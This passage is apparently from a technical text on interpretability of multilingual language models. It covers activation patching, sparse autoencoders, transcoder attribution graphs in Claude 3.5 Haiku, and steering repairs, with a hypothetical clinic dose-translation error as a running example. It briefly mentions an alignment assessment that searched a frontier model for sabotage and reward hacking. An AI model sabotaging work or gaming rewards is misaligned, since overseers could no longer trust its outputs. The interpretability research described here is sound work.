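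The patch directly affected only the first output token, but most outputs ended up in English. Later tokens could attend to the patched position, and the model may also have continued in the language of its first word.

Qian and Scherrer describe the switch as a default to English. Patching alone is limited evidence for this, because the successful prompts explicitly asked for English and their states might have carried that request. A logit-lens test adds some support. When the prompt asked for Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. But the logit lens can be biased towards certain words regardless of the text. Qian and Scherrer also found that the early switch extended to other well-resourced languages written in the Latin alphabet.

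### Content at layer 17

To test whether the copied activations carried content, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs of translation directions, such as Kashmiri–English and Hindi–English. Both directions in each pair had the same target language, so a switch in output language could not explain an improvement. At layer 17, the matched donor raised chrF++ by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35 and the mean donor lowered it by 0.34.

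If just any state from a successful run could help, the shuffled donor would have helped too. Instead it made translations worse, which suggests that it carried content from the wrong sentence. The matched donor's advantage over the shuffled one grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to more than 4 at layer 17. However, the matched donor itself helped only slightly, so one state carried just a small part of what made the successful translation better.

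The second test used 943 cases in which the model answered a four-option reading question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy in the failing language rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. The shuffled and mean donors levelled off at 26% and 24%.

The controls are essential because Qian and Scherrer had selected questions that the model got wrong. Its accuracy without patching was only 10%, so a patch that merely disrupted the model and made it guess would raise accuracy to about 25%. The shuffled and mean donors did no better than that, but the matched donor did much better.

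The matched donor may have supplied only the answer letter rather than an understanding of the passage, since the last state before the answer may already contain the chosen letter. At layer 17, the patched model gave the same answer as the successful run 80% of the time. If the state does contain the letter, a shuffled donor would supply the letter for another question, which would be right about a quarter of the time. The result shows that information about the right answer is available at layer 17, but not whether that information is the passage's meaning or only the answer letter.

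### Other languages around layer 24

When the successful direction had another kind of target language, the switch happened less often and usually began at layers 22–24. Patching changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases and from Khmer to Hindi in up to 42%. For closely related languages, it changed the output from Nynorsk to Swedish in up to 12% of cases and from Ukrainian to Russian in up to 8%.

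The layer for each pair was the median over the outputs that switched, so the figures for related languages depend on a small minority of cases. Kashmiri was an exception because the model translated into it so badly that almost any donor could change the output language, starting at layer 17.

These results can be reconciled with Dumas and colleagues' finding that the output language came before the concept. Their example switched the output to Italian, which uses the Latin alphabet and has plenty of training text, so Qian and Scherrer's account would put it with English in the early group. The clinic's Spanish probably belongs there too, so the engineer should not assume that the clinic's model settles on Spanish as late as layer 24.

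### Testing sparse features

Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the English switch with features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. They first measured how well the top 50 features could rebuild the average difference between successful and failing states:

R² = 1 − (squared length of the part the features miss) / (squared length of the difference)

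For the six English pairs, average R² was 0.80 at layer 13 but fell to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, where patching switched the output to English. It rose back to 0.76 at layer 17. Doubling the number of features raised R² at layer 15 only to 0.54, so about half of the difference was still missing.

They then chose features associated with each language, inspected them by hand and kept three to seven per layer. They tried removing the features for the failing run's language, adding those for English, and doing both. Patching with the matched, mean and mean-difference donors had produced English in 76–97% of outputs, but with every feature set they tested, the share stayed at the unpatched 0–5%. The result was the same with two dictionary sizes and with a fourfold increase in strength.

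For related languages, by contrast, the top 50 features captured 91–95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish, or Ukrainian and Russian, at layers 24–25, yet changing features did not switch the output. Poor feature selection is unlikely to explain this, since the features captured so much of the difference. Even patching in the complete matched state switched only 6–7% of outputs, compared with 0–3% without a patch, so the features had almost no effect to reproduce. The choice between related languages may depend on states at other positions.

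Features did help distinguish general information from information about a particular sentence. Qian and Scherrer removed from the matched donor every feature that was active in fewer than 90% of the sentences for that pair of directions. This improved the English outputs by 4.60 chrF++ points at layer 16, but worsened them by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 points at layer 28. Restoring the state's original length made no difference, and removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features did more harm. Sentence-specific features therefore began to help at layer 17, where the matched donor had also begun to outperform the others.

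### Does the order hold in other models?

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiment on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Reconstruction fidelity in the table is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's error length to the hidden state's length, so perfect reconstruction would score 1.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
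| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Related target languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reconstruction fidelity | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |
| Did the tested features switch the output to English? | no | no | not tested |

The order was the same in all three models, but the boundary between language and content was less clear in Llama. This was because Llama's English switch built up gradually over layers 10–13, and the matched donor already had a small but significant advantage at layer 13.

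Qian and Scherrer could not run the feature test on Llama because its autoencoder missed too much of the hidden state. At a fidelity of 0.26, the error is almost three-quarters as long as the state. They found no feature that responded to only one language, so they had none suitable to add or remove. Qwen's negative result is also hard to interpret, because its autoencoder missed between 27% and 55% of the state by the same measure. Only Gemma's result is good evidence that these features cannot reproduce the switch.

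Other patching studies suggest that the order depends on the task and the model. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that on factual questions XGLM first encoded the relation, such as "capital of", then the language, and finally the answer. Dumas and colleagues call this the opposite of the order they found, which is true for the relation but not for the answer, since the answer still came after the language. In *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), language and part of speech changed together at layer 15 in Aya Expanse but further apart in mGPT and Llama-3.

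Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the attention heads involved in translation. They took prompts with five example translations and corrupted the examples, either by putting the translations in other languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. Then they copied in each head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the correct next token became. In each model, fewer than 1% of heads made a marked difference. The heads that restored the correct language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning.

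Switching off 1% of the language heads in Gemma-3-12B left it unable to keep to the target language when translating out of English. When translating into English, it still wrote in English. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is a strong default, which the language heads normally override. The evidence for this is mixed, because the instructions for translating into English named it as the target, and when translating out of English the altered model switched between several languages within a sentence instead of settling on English.

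In Gemma-3-4B, the two strongest language heads for English–French translation were in layers 24 and 17. Qian and Scherrer also found a language effect near layer 24, but a content effect at layer 17. The two studies agree only partly about where the model handles language, perhaps because a head can write information at one layer that affects the output only later.

### When a patch changes nothing

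Qian and Scherrer changed one position and one layer at a time. If a patch has no effect, the signal may still be at other positions or copied in several places. In a preliminary test, patching the source sentence did not change the probability of the reference translation when both directions had the same source. They therefore patched only the last token in the rest of the study, so their layer numbers describe when information affects the output from that position, not where the model computes it.

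The study also covers only three pretrained models, none of them instruction-tuned, so the clinic's assistant may behave differently. The automatic score used to select the sentences may be less reliable for languages with little text, such as Kashmiri. Scale is also a practical problem, since the experiments took about 16,500 GPU hours.

The clinic's engineer could still use the donor controls. Suppose the model gets the dose right when it translates the same instruction from German into Spanish. She could copy the state at *tableta* from that run into the failing English–Spanish one, then repeat the test with states from other German instructions. If only the matched state produced *una*, it probably supplied information about this dose. If the others worked equally well, the patch might have supplied a general signal for translating into Spanish, or it might have disturbed the scores just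 enough to reverse *once*'s lead of only 0.2.

If no patched state at *tableta* corrected the dose, the fault could still lie in the network's hidden states. The later layers might be getting the wrong meaning from the state at the English "once", so she would need to patch that position too, or several positions together. Even after a successful patch, she would have to find which heads and neurons produced the faulty state.

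## Tracing circuits from input to output

The clinic's engineer would learn from a successful patch that the state at *tableta* carries the error, but not how the model computed that state from "once a day". For that she would need the chain of steps between the two, which researchers call a circuit. Circuits made of neurons are hard to interpret because many neurons are polysemantic. The features of a sparse autoencoder are easier to label, but each autoencoder describes the hidden state at a single layer, not the computation between layers. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a way to connect features from the prompt to the next word, and tried it on the same question in English, French and Chinese.

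### Replacing the MLPs

The method relies on transcoders, which take an MLP's input and predict its output using features that are mostly zero. A transcoder is therefore a sparse substitute for the MLP's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. If u_l is the input of the MLP in layer l, the encoder computes the strengths of that layer's features as

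f_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l u_l)

where JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The predicted output of the MLP adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

m_l = D_1→l f_1 + D_2→l f_2 + … + D_l→l f_l

The decoder matrix D_k→l carries features from layer k to layer l. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

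Letting each feature write to several layers shortens the chains of features in a circuit. When Ameisen and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer of an 18-layer research model, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of seven consecutive features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder produces a replacement model that is not very accurate. The best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because they were ones where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

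Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs back in as error terms, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Fixing these values also removes every nonlinear step between features, so a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.

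### A small graph in two languages

An attribution graph is a diagram of those contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later node t has the value

edge = f_s × w_s→t

where f_s is the strength of the feature and w_s→t adds up all the routes from s to t through the hidden state and the fixed attention heads.

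In an invented example, a model completes a Spanish sentence that means *The opposite of "small" is "*, and the candidate completions are *grande* and "big". The table shows what each active node contributes to the nodes after it.

| From | To "say large" | To *grande* | To "big" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small" feature, strength 2 | 2 | | |
| "Opposite" feature, strength 1 | 1 | | |
| Error term | 1 | | |
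| "Say large" feature, strength 4 | | 2 | 3 |
| Spanish quotation-mark feature, strength 2 | | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 2 |

*Grande* wins by 4 to 2. In the English version, the first four rows are the same, but an English quotation-mark feature replaces the Spanish one. It contributes −1 to *grande* and nothing to "big", so "big" wins by 3 to 1. The two languages share the step from "small" to "large" and differ only in the feature that selects the output language. English has an advantage in this example, because "big" would win by 3 to 2 if neither quotation-mark feature were active.

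Real graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output. They divide the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, by the total size of all edges into the same node. If the matrix P holds these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

In the Spanish example, *grande* gets half of its input from "say large" and half from the quotation-mark feature. "Say large" gets half of its input from "small", so the influence of "small" on *grande* is 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. The "opposite" feature and the error term each have an influence of 0.125.

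Pruning then keeps the most influential nodes, typically until they account for about 80% of the total influence. In the example, the five scores add up to 1.5, and the top three make up 1.25 of that, or about 83%, so pruning would remove the "opposite" feature, although the question makes no sense without it. In practice, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

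### Three swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Their transcoder had 30 million features. They labelled the features, then grouped those with related meanings by hand.

The three graphs had much the same layout as the invented one. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness. Features for an opening quotation mark in the prompt's language, along with other cues, helped select the output language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so even shared features varied a good deal in how much they influenced each answer.

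Graphs describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on Claude itself. In each test, they suppressed one group of features and activated another.

| Swap | Where they made it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Antonym" for "synonym" | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" for "hot" | Early layers, at the word for "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
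| One language for another | First few layers, last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two swaps are the best evidence that languages share features, because features taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. If the model had used separate French features for antonyms and synonyms, the English ones should have had little effect in French. However, the synonym features were set to six times their strength in an ordinary synonym prompt. The answer switched at about four times the ordinary strength in every language. This suggests a common mechanism, but it also means that the test took the model outside its normal range.

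To measure how common this is beyond one example, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. They then divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in at least one. If 300 features are active in the English, 250 in the French and 150 in both, then 400 are active in at least one, and the overlap is 150/400, or 37.5%. They compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared few features in the first and last layers and many more in the middle ones.

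Features overlapped more across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the gap was most noticeable for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues link shared features to greater capability. Two models are not enough to establish this link, since they may differ in training data as well as size. Machine translations may also follow the original wording closely, which could raise the overlap in both models.

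In 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied grammar in multilingual and single-language models and found evidence of a common circuit for grammatical processes that English and Chinese share.

### English as the default output

English had an advantage in Claude, much as it did in the invented graph. The shared features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on "large" or "big" than on the French or Chinese words, which depended more on separate features that produce a specific word in a specific language. The English quotation-mark features had only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for largeness. They worked mainly by suppressing features that would have suppressed "large" and favoured its equivalent in other languages.

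A feature can be active in every language and still add most to the scores of English words, which may explain part of the disagreement over English as a pivot language. The logit lens would then show English in the middle layers, while a count of shared features would show no preference for English. Lindsey and colleagues describe a multilingual representation with English as the default output, which is a claim about the later part of the computation.

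### Models trained with less English, or none

Claude's graphs cannot show whether this arrangement depends on a large share of English in the training data. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2026). English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million weights on web text and a 4-layer model with about 69 million on simple stories. They also trained a 12-layer model on the four non-English languages alone.

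They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of text in each language, which avoids the bias that mostly English text can introduce. They then gave each feature a multilingual score. It uses the same entropy as LAPE, the score for finding language-specific neurons, but they calculated it from each language's share of the short text sequences that activate the feature, and scaled it to between 0 and 1. For example, a feature scores 0.99 if its 100 strongest sequences are 24 in English, 22 in French, 20 in German, 18 in Arabic and 16 in Chinese, and 0.24 if 92 are in French and 2 are in each of the other four languages.

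In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5–6, so languages can share their middle layers without English as a pivot.

Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture. Their 4-layer models are evidence against that, because the score was similar in every layer. The pattern seems to require a certain depth, and perhaps other conditions that these experiments did not vary.

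Attribution graphs showed the same three stages for prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". But when the next word was a preposition or determiner, the graphs consisted mostly of language-specific features. In Spanish, *una* can mean "one" or be the indefinite article "a", so it is hard to predict which pattern the clinic's prompt would follow.

### Features that select the output language

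The last layers contained a few features that were active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. Harrasse and colleagues set one language's features to zero and added another's, with strengths taken from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but ranking it first usually required changing other features too, or trying a range of strengths. These late features therefore help choose the language but do not fully control it.

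English had fewer of these high-frequency features than the other languages, both in the models trained for the study and in Llama-3.2-1B. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' account of English as a default language, which should need fewer such features.

The further claim that other languages' features converge on English as its share of the data grows is unreliable. Harrasse and colleagues report that 77% of the features specific to another language were also specific to English when English had its lowest share of the data, and 84% when it had its highest. But they define a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Each sequence is in one language, so a feature could be specific to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly evenly between them, which means the definition and the figures cannot both be right.

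### Why the Arabic answers failed

The models did worse outside English even when each language made up 20% of the training text. Harrasse and colleagues examined this with prompts such as *The opposite of "men" is "*. They found two competing paths in the graphs. One went through a group of features for men and women and favoured "women", and the other copied "men" from the prompt. When the model answered wrongly, the group of features was usually weak or missing.

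They blame this partly on how the tokeniser splits Arabic words. They built its vocabulary from equal amounts of text in each language, but its tokens still matched Arabic words poorly.

| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Match between tokens and meaningful word parts (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Tokens that are meaningless fragments | 89% | 58% |

The tokenizer splits the English word "reading" into "read" and "ing", which both mean something. It splits the Arabic for "the radar", *al-radar*, into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". In Arabic graphs, the layers up to layer 3 put words back together, and the tokens had weaker connections to the features needed for the answer.

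To test this account, Harrasse and colleagues strengthened the features for the right answer and weakened the copying features, which corrected the failures they examined. But they tried multipliers of up to 30 in each direction, and pushing a model hard enough towards "women" may produce that word whatever caused the original mistake. The result therefore shows that these features are sufficient for the right answer, but it doesn't show that their weakness caused the wrong one.

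Word splitting also cannot be the whole explanation. The features for men and women were missing in Arabic when the training text was 90% English and 2.5% Arabic, but present when it was 50% English and 12.5% Arabic, although the tokeniser was the same. Training two otherwise identical models with different ways of splitting Arabic would separate the effect of splitting from that of Arabic's share of the text, but the study used only one tokeniser. The clinic's case may involve the opposite problem, because *once* could be a single token with two meanings rather than a word split into pieces.

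### German training and Arabic features

Harrasse and colleagues also trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German alone to see which features changed as it improved. They continued training the transcoder on the new model's hidden states and compared each feature's direction before and after, counting a cosine below 0.5 as a large change. Most large changes were in the late layers, and many of the changed features made words in the language of the new training text more likely.

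Features for other languages also changed. After training on German, the group with large changes contained more Arabic features, and training on Chinese had similar effects on French and Arabic. The paper is inconsistent about which of its two groups is which, so the direction of this result is not completely certain. Harrasse and colleagues read the result as a hint that the languages occupy overlapping parts of the hidden state. German and Arabic are unrelated and use different scripts, so an engineer could not assume that a change aimed at one language would affect only its relatives.

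Some of the change may come from the transcoder instead of the model, since further training can alter the transcoder's features even when the model's hidden states stay the same. Continuing to train the transcoder on the original model would show how large this effect is. Features can also change without changing the model's answers, so the result does not establish that German training made the model better or worse at Arabic.

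### Why the model attended to a word

Both studies took the attention weights as given, so a graph can show what a head carried from one token to another, but not why it attended to that token. This limitation affected the central step in the antonym prompts, from "small" to "large", where the antonym features seemed to act by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a counterexample to their own method.

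Circuit tracing also works poorly on multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active at option B, but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Similarly, if a head at *tableta* copied the spelling of "once", a graph might show the copying but not why the head attended to that word.

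*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a way to explain attention weights in terms of pairs of interacting features and include that explanation in the graph. The multilingual graphs of Claude predate this method, so they lack this explanation.

### Errors and skipped steps

Error terms limit how far back a graph can trace an output, because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, error terms accounted for roughly 20–25% of the influence on the output. The problem is worst on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and they could not trace why Claude refused. A dose expression that was rare in the transcoder's training data could have the same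 effect.

A transcoder can also predict the right outputs while computing them differently from the model. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another, but the cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. The sparsity penalty is a reason to expect such shortcuts, since it depends on a feature's strength and on the length of the vector formed by joining its decoder directions for all layers.

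In the clinic example, suppose the model converts "once" into the number one in layer 10 and the number into *una* in layer 20. Two features that each write a direction of length 1 incur a total penalty of about 2, while a single early feature that writes both directions incurs about √2, or 1.41. If the single feature predicts both results well enough, training favours it, and the graph shows "once" leading straight to *una*. The graph would then omit the intermediate number, so the engineer couldn't use it to check whether the model had the right number before putting it into Spanish.

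Tests on the real models partly support the method. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and measured the effects on later features, which had a correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for a path from an English word in an early layer to a Spanish one near the output.

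### One prompt at a time

A graph explains one next-token prediction for one prompt. To test how well such explanations apply to other prompts, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during". They found no feature that was active in all twelve, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into many narrower features. The engineer could therefore trace the error for tablets and still not know whether the model uses the same path for capsules.

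Graphs normally include only active features, which makes errors of omission particularly hard to trace. If the model wrote *once* because a feature for "say *una vez*" failed to activate, that feature would not appear in the graph of the error. The engineer could find it by making a second graph for a prompt where the model gives the right dose and comparing the two. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts this way to find "can't answer" features, which were active for an invented name but suppressed for a famous one.

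A researcher tracing a circuit should expect most attempts to fail. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are the successes. They say that when the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours, and tests on the model itself take additional time.

Training the transcoder takes more computing time, but the same transcoder can be reused for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for a model with 9 billion weights and a larger dictionary. Groups outside Anthropic can now avoid some of the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making graphs of publicly available models, and Neuronpedia has published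 replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale.

The largest model in Harrasse and colleagues' study had about a billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the small model of its generation. Anthropic has since experimented with attribution graphs on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, as part of the alignment assessment described in its February 2026 system card. Anthropic was looking for behaviour such as sabotage and reward hacking, so the assessment does not show whether the circuits found in Haiku also handle French and Chinese in a frontier model.

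## Using a located fault to repair the model

A diagnosis implies which repairs should work. If a few neurons in the last layers cause the clinic's model to replace *una vez* with *once*, changing those neurons should correct the dose without harming other sentences or languages. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a general procedure of locating the components behind a behaviour, steering them, and using the result to improve the model.

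A successful repair is only weak evidence that the engineer has found the fault, because almost any disturbance could reverse *once*'s small lead over *una*. The engineer would also need to show that an equally large change elsewhere in the network does not correct the dose. Researchers have tried repairs for wrong facts and for replies in the wrong language, but have not always made this comparison.

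### Skipping the last layers

A model may answer a factual question correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where such errors arise. They tested Llama-2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven, using 2,619 facts and prompts such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the right answer, both in the language of the question and in English.

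In Llama-2, the right answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From about layer 28 of 32, the English version fell while the other kept rising. When the model answered wrongly, the right answer also rose in the middle layers, but a wrong word in the language of the question overtook it near the end. For example, when the question about Canada was in Chinese, the middle layers favoured "Ottawa", but the model wrote the Chinese for "Toronto".

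Wang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the fact in a shared representation but loses it when converting that representation into a specific language. However, "Toronto" is not a mistranslation of "Ottawa", so the model may also have a separate association between Canada and Toronto in Chinese that competes with the right answer. The evidence is average rankings and selected examples, which do not show what share of the errors follows this pattern.

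Their repair replaces the last layers with a linear function:

f(h) = βWh + b

Here h is the hidden state at an intermediate layer. W is the average rate at which the final hidden state changes with h, b is the average remainder, and β is a scaling factor. Wang and colleagues estimated a separate function for each language, using 25 correctly answered questions for each type of fact.

The tuned-lens example shows how this could work for the clinic. The output rows were (1, 2) for *una* and (2, −2) for *once*, and the later layers added (2, 1) to a state of (1, 0), so *una* outscored *once* by 5 to 4. Suppose the same happens after layer 30 in every correct run. In the failing run, attention brings in different information from the earlier words, the last layers add (2, 0.7), and *once* outscores *una* by 4.6 to 4.4. A shortcut estimated from the correct runs would always add (2, 1), so the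 model would write *una*.

The shortcut improved accuracy in every language tested. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the five languages that have plenty of training text and results for both models.

| Language | Llama-2, unchanged | Llama-2, shortcut | BLOOM, unchanged | BLOOM, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.4 | 85.1 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Spanish | 78.4 | 81.2 | 43.6 | 54.8 |
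| French | 78.1 | 82.5 | 46.9 | 56.0 |
| Vietnamese | 73.3 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 62.4 |
| Chinese | 53.9 | 61.4 | 35.5 | 43.9 |
| Average of all languages tested | 71.5 | 76.1 | 43.2 | 51.7 |

Consistency between languages, measured as the overlap in correct answers, also rose by 5 to 6 points in both models. Using Google Translate to translate the questions into English and the answers back did much worse, at 53.9% for Llama-2, partly because the translator handled names badly.

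The gains in English suggest that the shortcut corrects something more general about the last layers than a failure to change language. If Llama-2's intermediate layers already favour English words, its English answers should need little or no change of language, but they improved more than its Spanish ones. English also gained more than any other language in BLOOM, though BLOOM's intermediate layers are less dominated by English, so its English answers may need some conversion too.

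The shortcut also leaves the first part of the change of language in place. That change begins around layer 28 in Llama-2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, but the shortcut worked best from layers 30 and 21. Wang and colleagues tested it on the full set of facts, including those they had used to estimate it, and chose β for each language to maximise accuracy, so the true gains may be somewhat smaller.

### Failing to retrieve a fact or failing to express it

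A model might also fail before the last layers, by never finding the fact. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two failures in Llama-3.2-3B. They used 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, with prompts that stopped just before the answer, such as "The official language in Canada is". The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly.

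For 21.7% of the wrong answers, the top word in a logit lens reading at layer 21 was the right answer in English. These errors were classed as failures to express the fact, and the other 78.3% as failures to retrieve it. By this count, the late failure that Wang and colleagues describe explains only a minority of the errors.

But the count depends heavily on the layer. Based on Lu and colleagues' tables, the correct English answer ranked first in about 12% of errors at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26. At layer 21, no correct English answer ranked first for about a quarter of the questions the model answered correctly. Either the model doesn't always retrieve facts through English, or the logit lens misses some of the English answers the model retrieves.

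Lu and colleagues designed a repair for each failure. For the expression failure, they built on the model's ability to translate the English answers, which it did correctly 56.1% of the time when explicitly prompted to translate. They took the average hidden state on the translation prompts, subtracted the average on the factual questions, and added the difference to the last token's state at layer 21.

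For retrieval, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of prompts with five solved examples, which help the model considerably. They then added twice this average at layer 3 for prompts without examples. Both vectors are the same for every language and type of fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions held back for testing.

| Language | Unchanged | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
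|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

As expected from the diagnosis, the translation vector raised the average chance of a correct final answer from 39.6% to 67.7% in cases where layer 21 already had the correct English answer. It also lowered English performance by 2.4 points, a small side effect in a language that needed no repair.

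Causal evidence also supports the recall vector. Lu and colleagues identified the five attention heads that mattered most for each type of fact in English, then switched them off while the model answered in other languages. This harmed answers that had been right but made little difference to wrong ones, so the failing runs did not seem to be using those heads. After they added the recall vector, switching off the heads also harmed the runs that had previously failed.

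However, the recall vector improved English by almost 11 points, so it was not only repairing a multilingual fault. The model may not have recognised that it should complete the prompt with a fact. When Lu and colleagues looked at questions that the translation vector had helped, the top word before the change was often nonsense such as "WHAT". Five examples in the prompt, which show a model what kind of answer to give, worked better than the vectors. Wang and colleagues' prompts gave a similar cue by ending with "The answer is:", and Llama-2 got 53.9% right in Chinese. The models and facts differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

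### Which failure produced the eleven tablets?

The prompt contains the dose, so the clinic's model doesn't have to recall it. Here the equivalent of retrieval is working out from "once a day" that the number is one, and the equivalent of expression is putting that number into Spanish.

A shortcut past the last layers could restore *una vez* if the middle layers represent the right number. If they already represent "eleven", a better final step would only make the model output the wrong number more reliably. The engineer could test this by estimating a shortcut from correctly translated doses and checking whether it corrects the mistranslated one. She should also try a random change of the same size for comparison.

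Lu and colleagues' translation vector would be a poor choice here. It moves the model from a state typical of factual questions towards one typical of translation prompts, and the clinic's prompt already asks for a translation.

Just lowering the score of *once* might correct the dose but break *a las once* ("at eleven o'clock"). That would show that the engineer had suppressed a token without correcting the model's understanding of "once".

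### Training on the same facts in many languages

A developer could skip the diagnosis and train the whole model to answer consistently. Von Rad and colleagues used the PolyFact questions to compare four ways of doing this, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DCO and CM-Align. SFT trains the model on the right answer in each language separately. DCO makes the model's probabilities for the candidate answers more alike across languages. CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages.

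The fourth method is a version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In each attempt here, the model answers the same multiple-choice question in 12 languages. The attempt scores 1 for each right answer, 0 for each wrong option and −0.5 for each reply that matches none of the options, plus a bonus of 1 if all 12 answers are right.

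The table gives percentages for the unchanged models and changes in percentage points for each method. The last two columns come from Wang and colleagues' set of facts, where the model has to write the answer itself.

| Model and method | Multiple choice, nine high-resource languages | Facts right in all 12 languages | Written answers, trained languages | Written answers, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
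| OLMo-2-7B, unchanged | 46.7 | 1.7 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| SFT | +4.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | +0.2 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, unchanged | 54.2 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| SFT | +6.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +2.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

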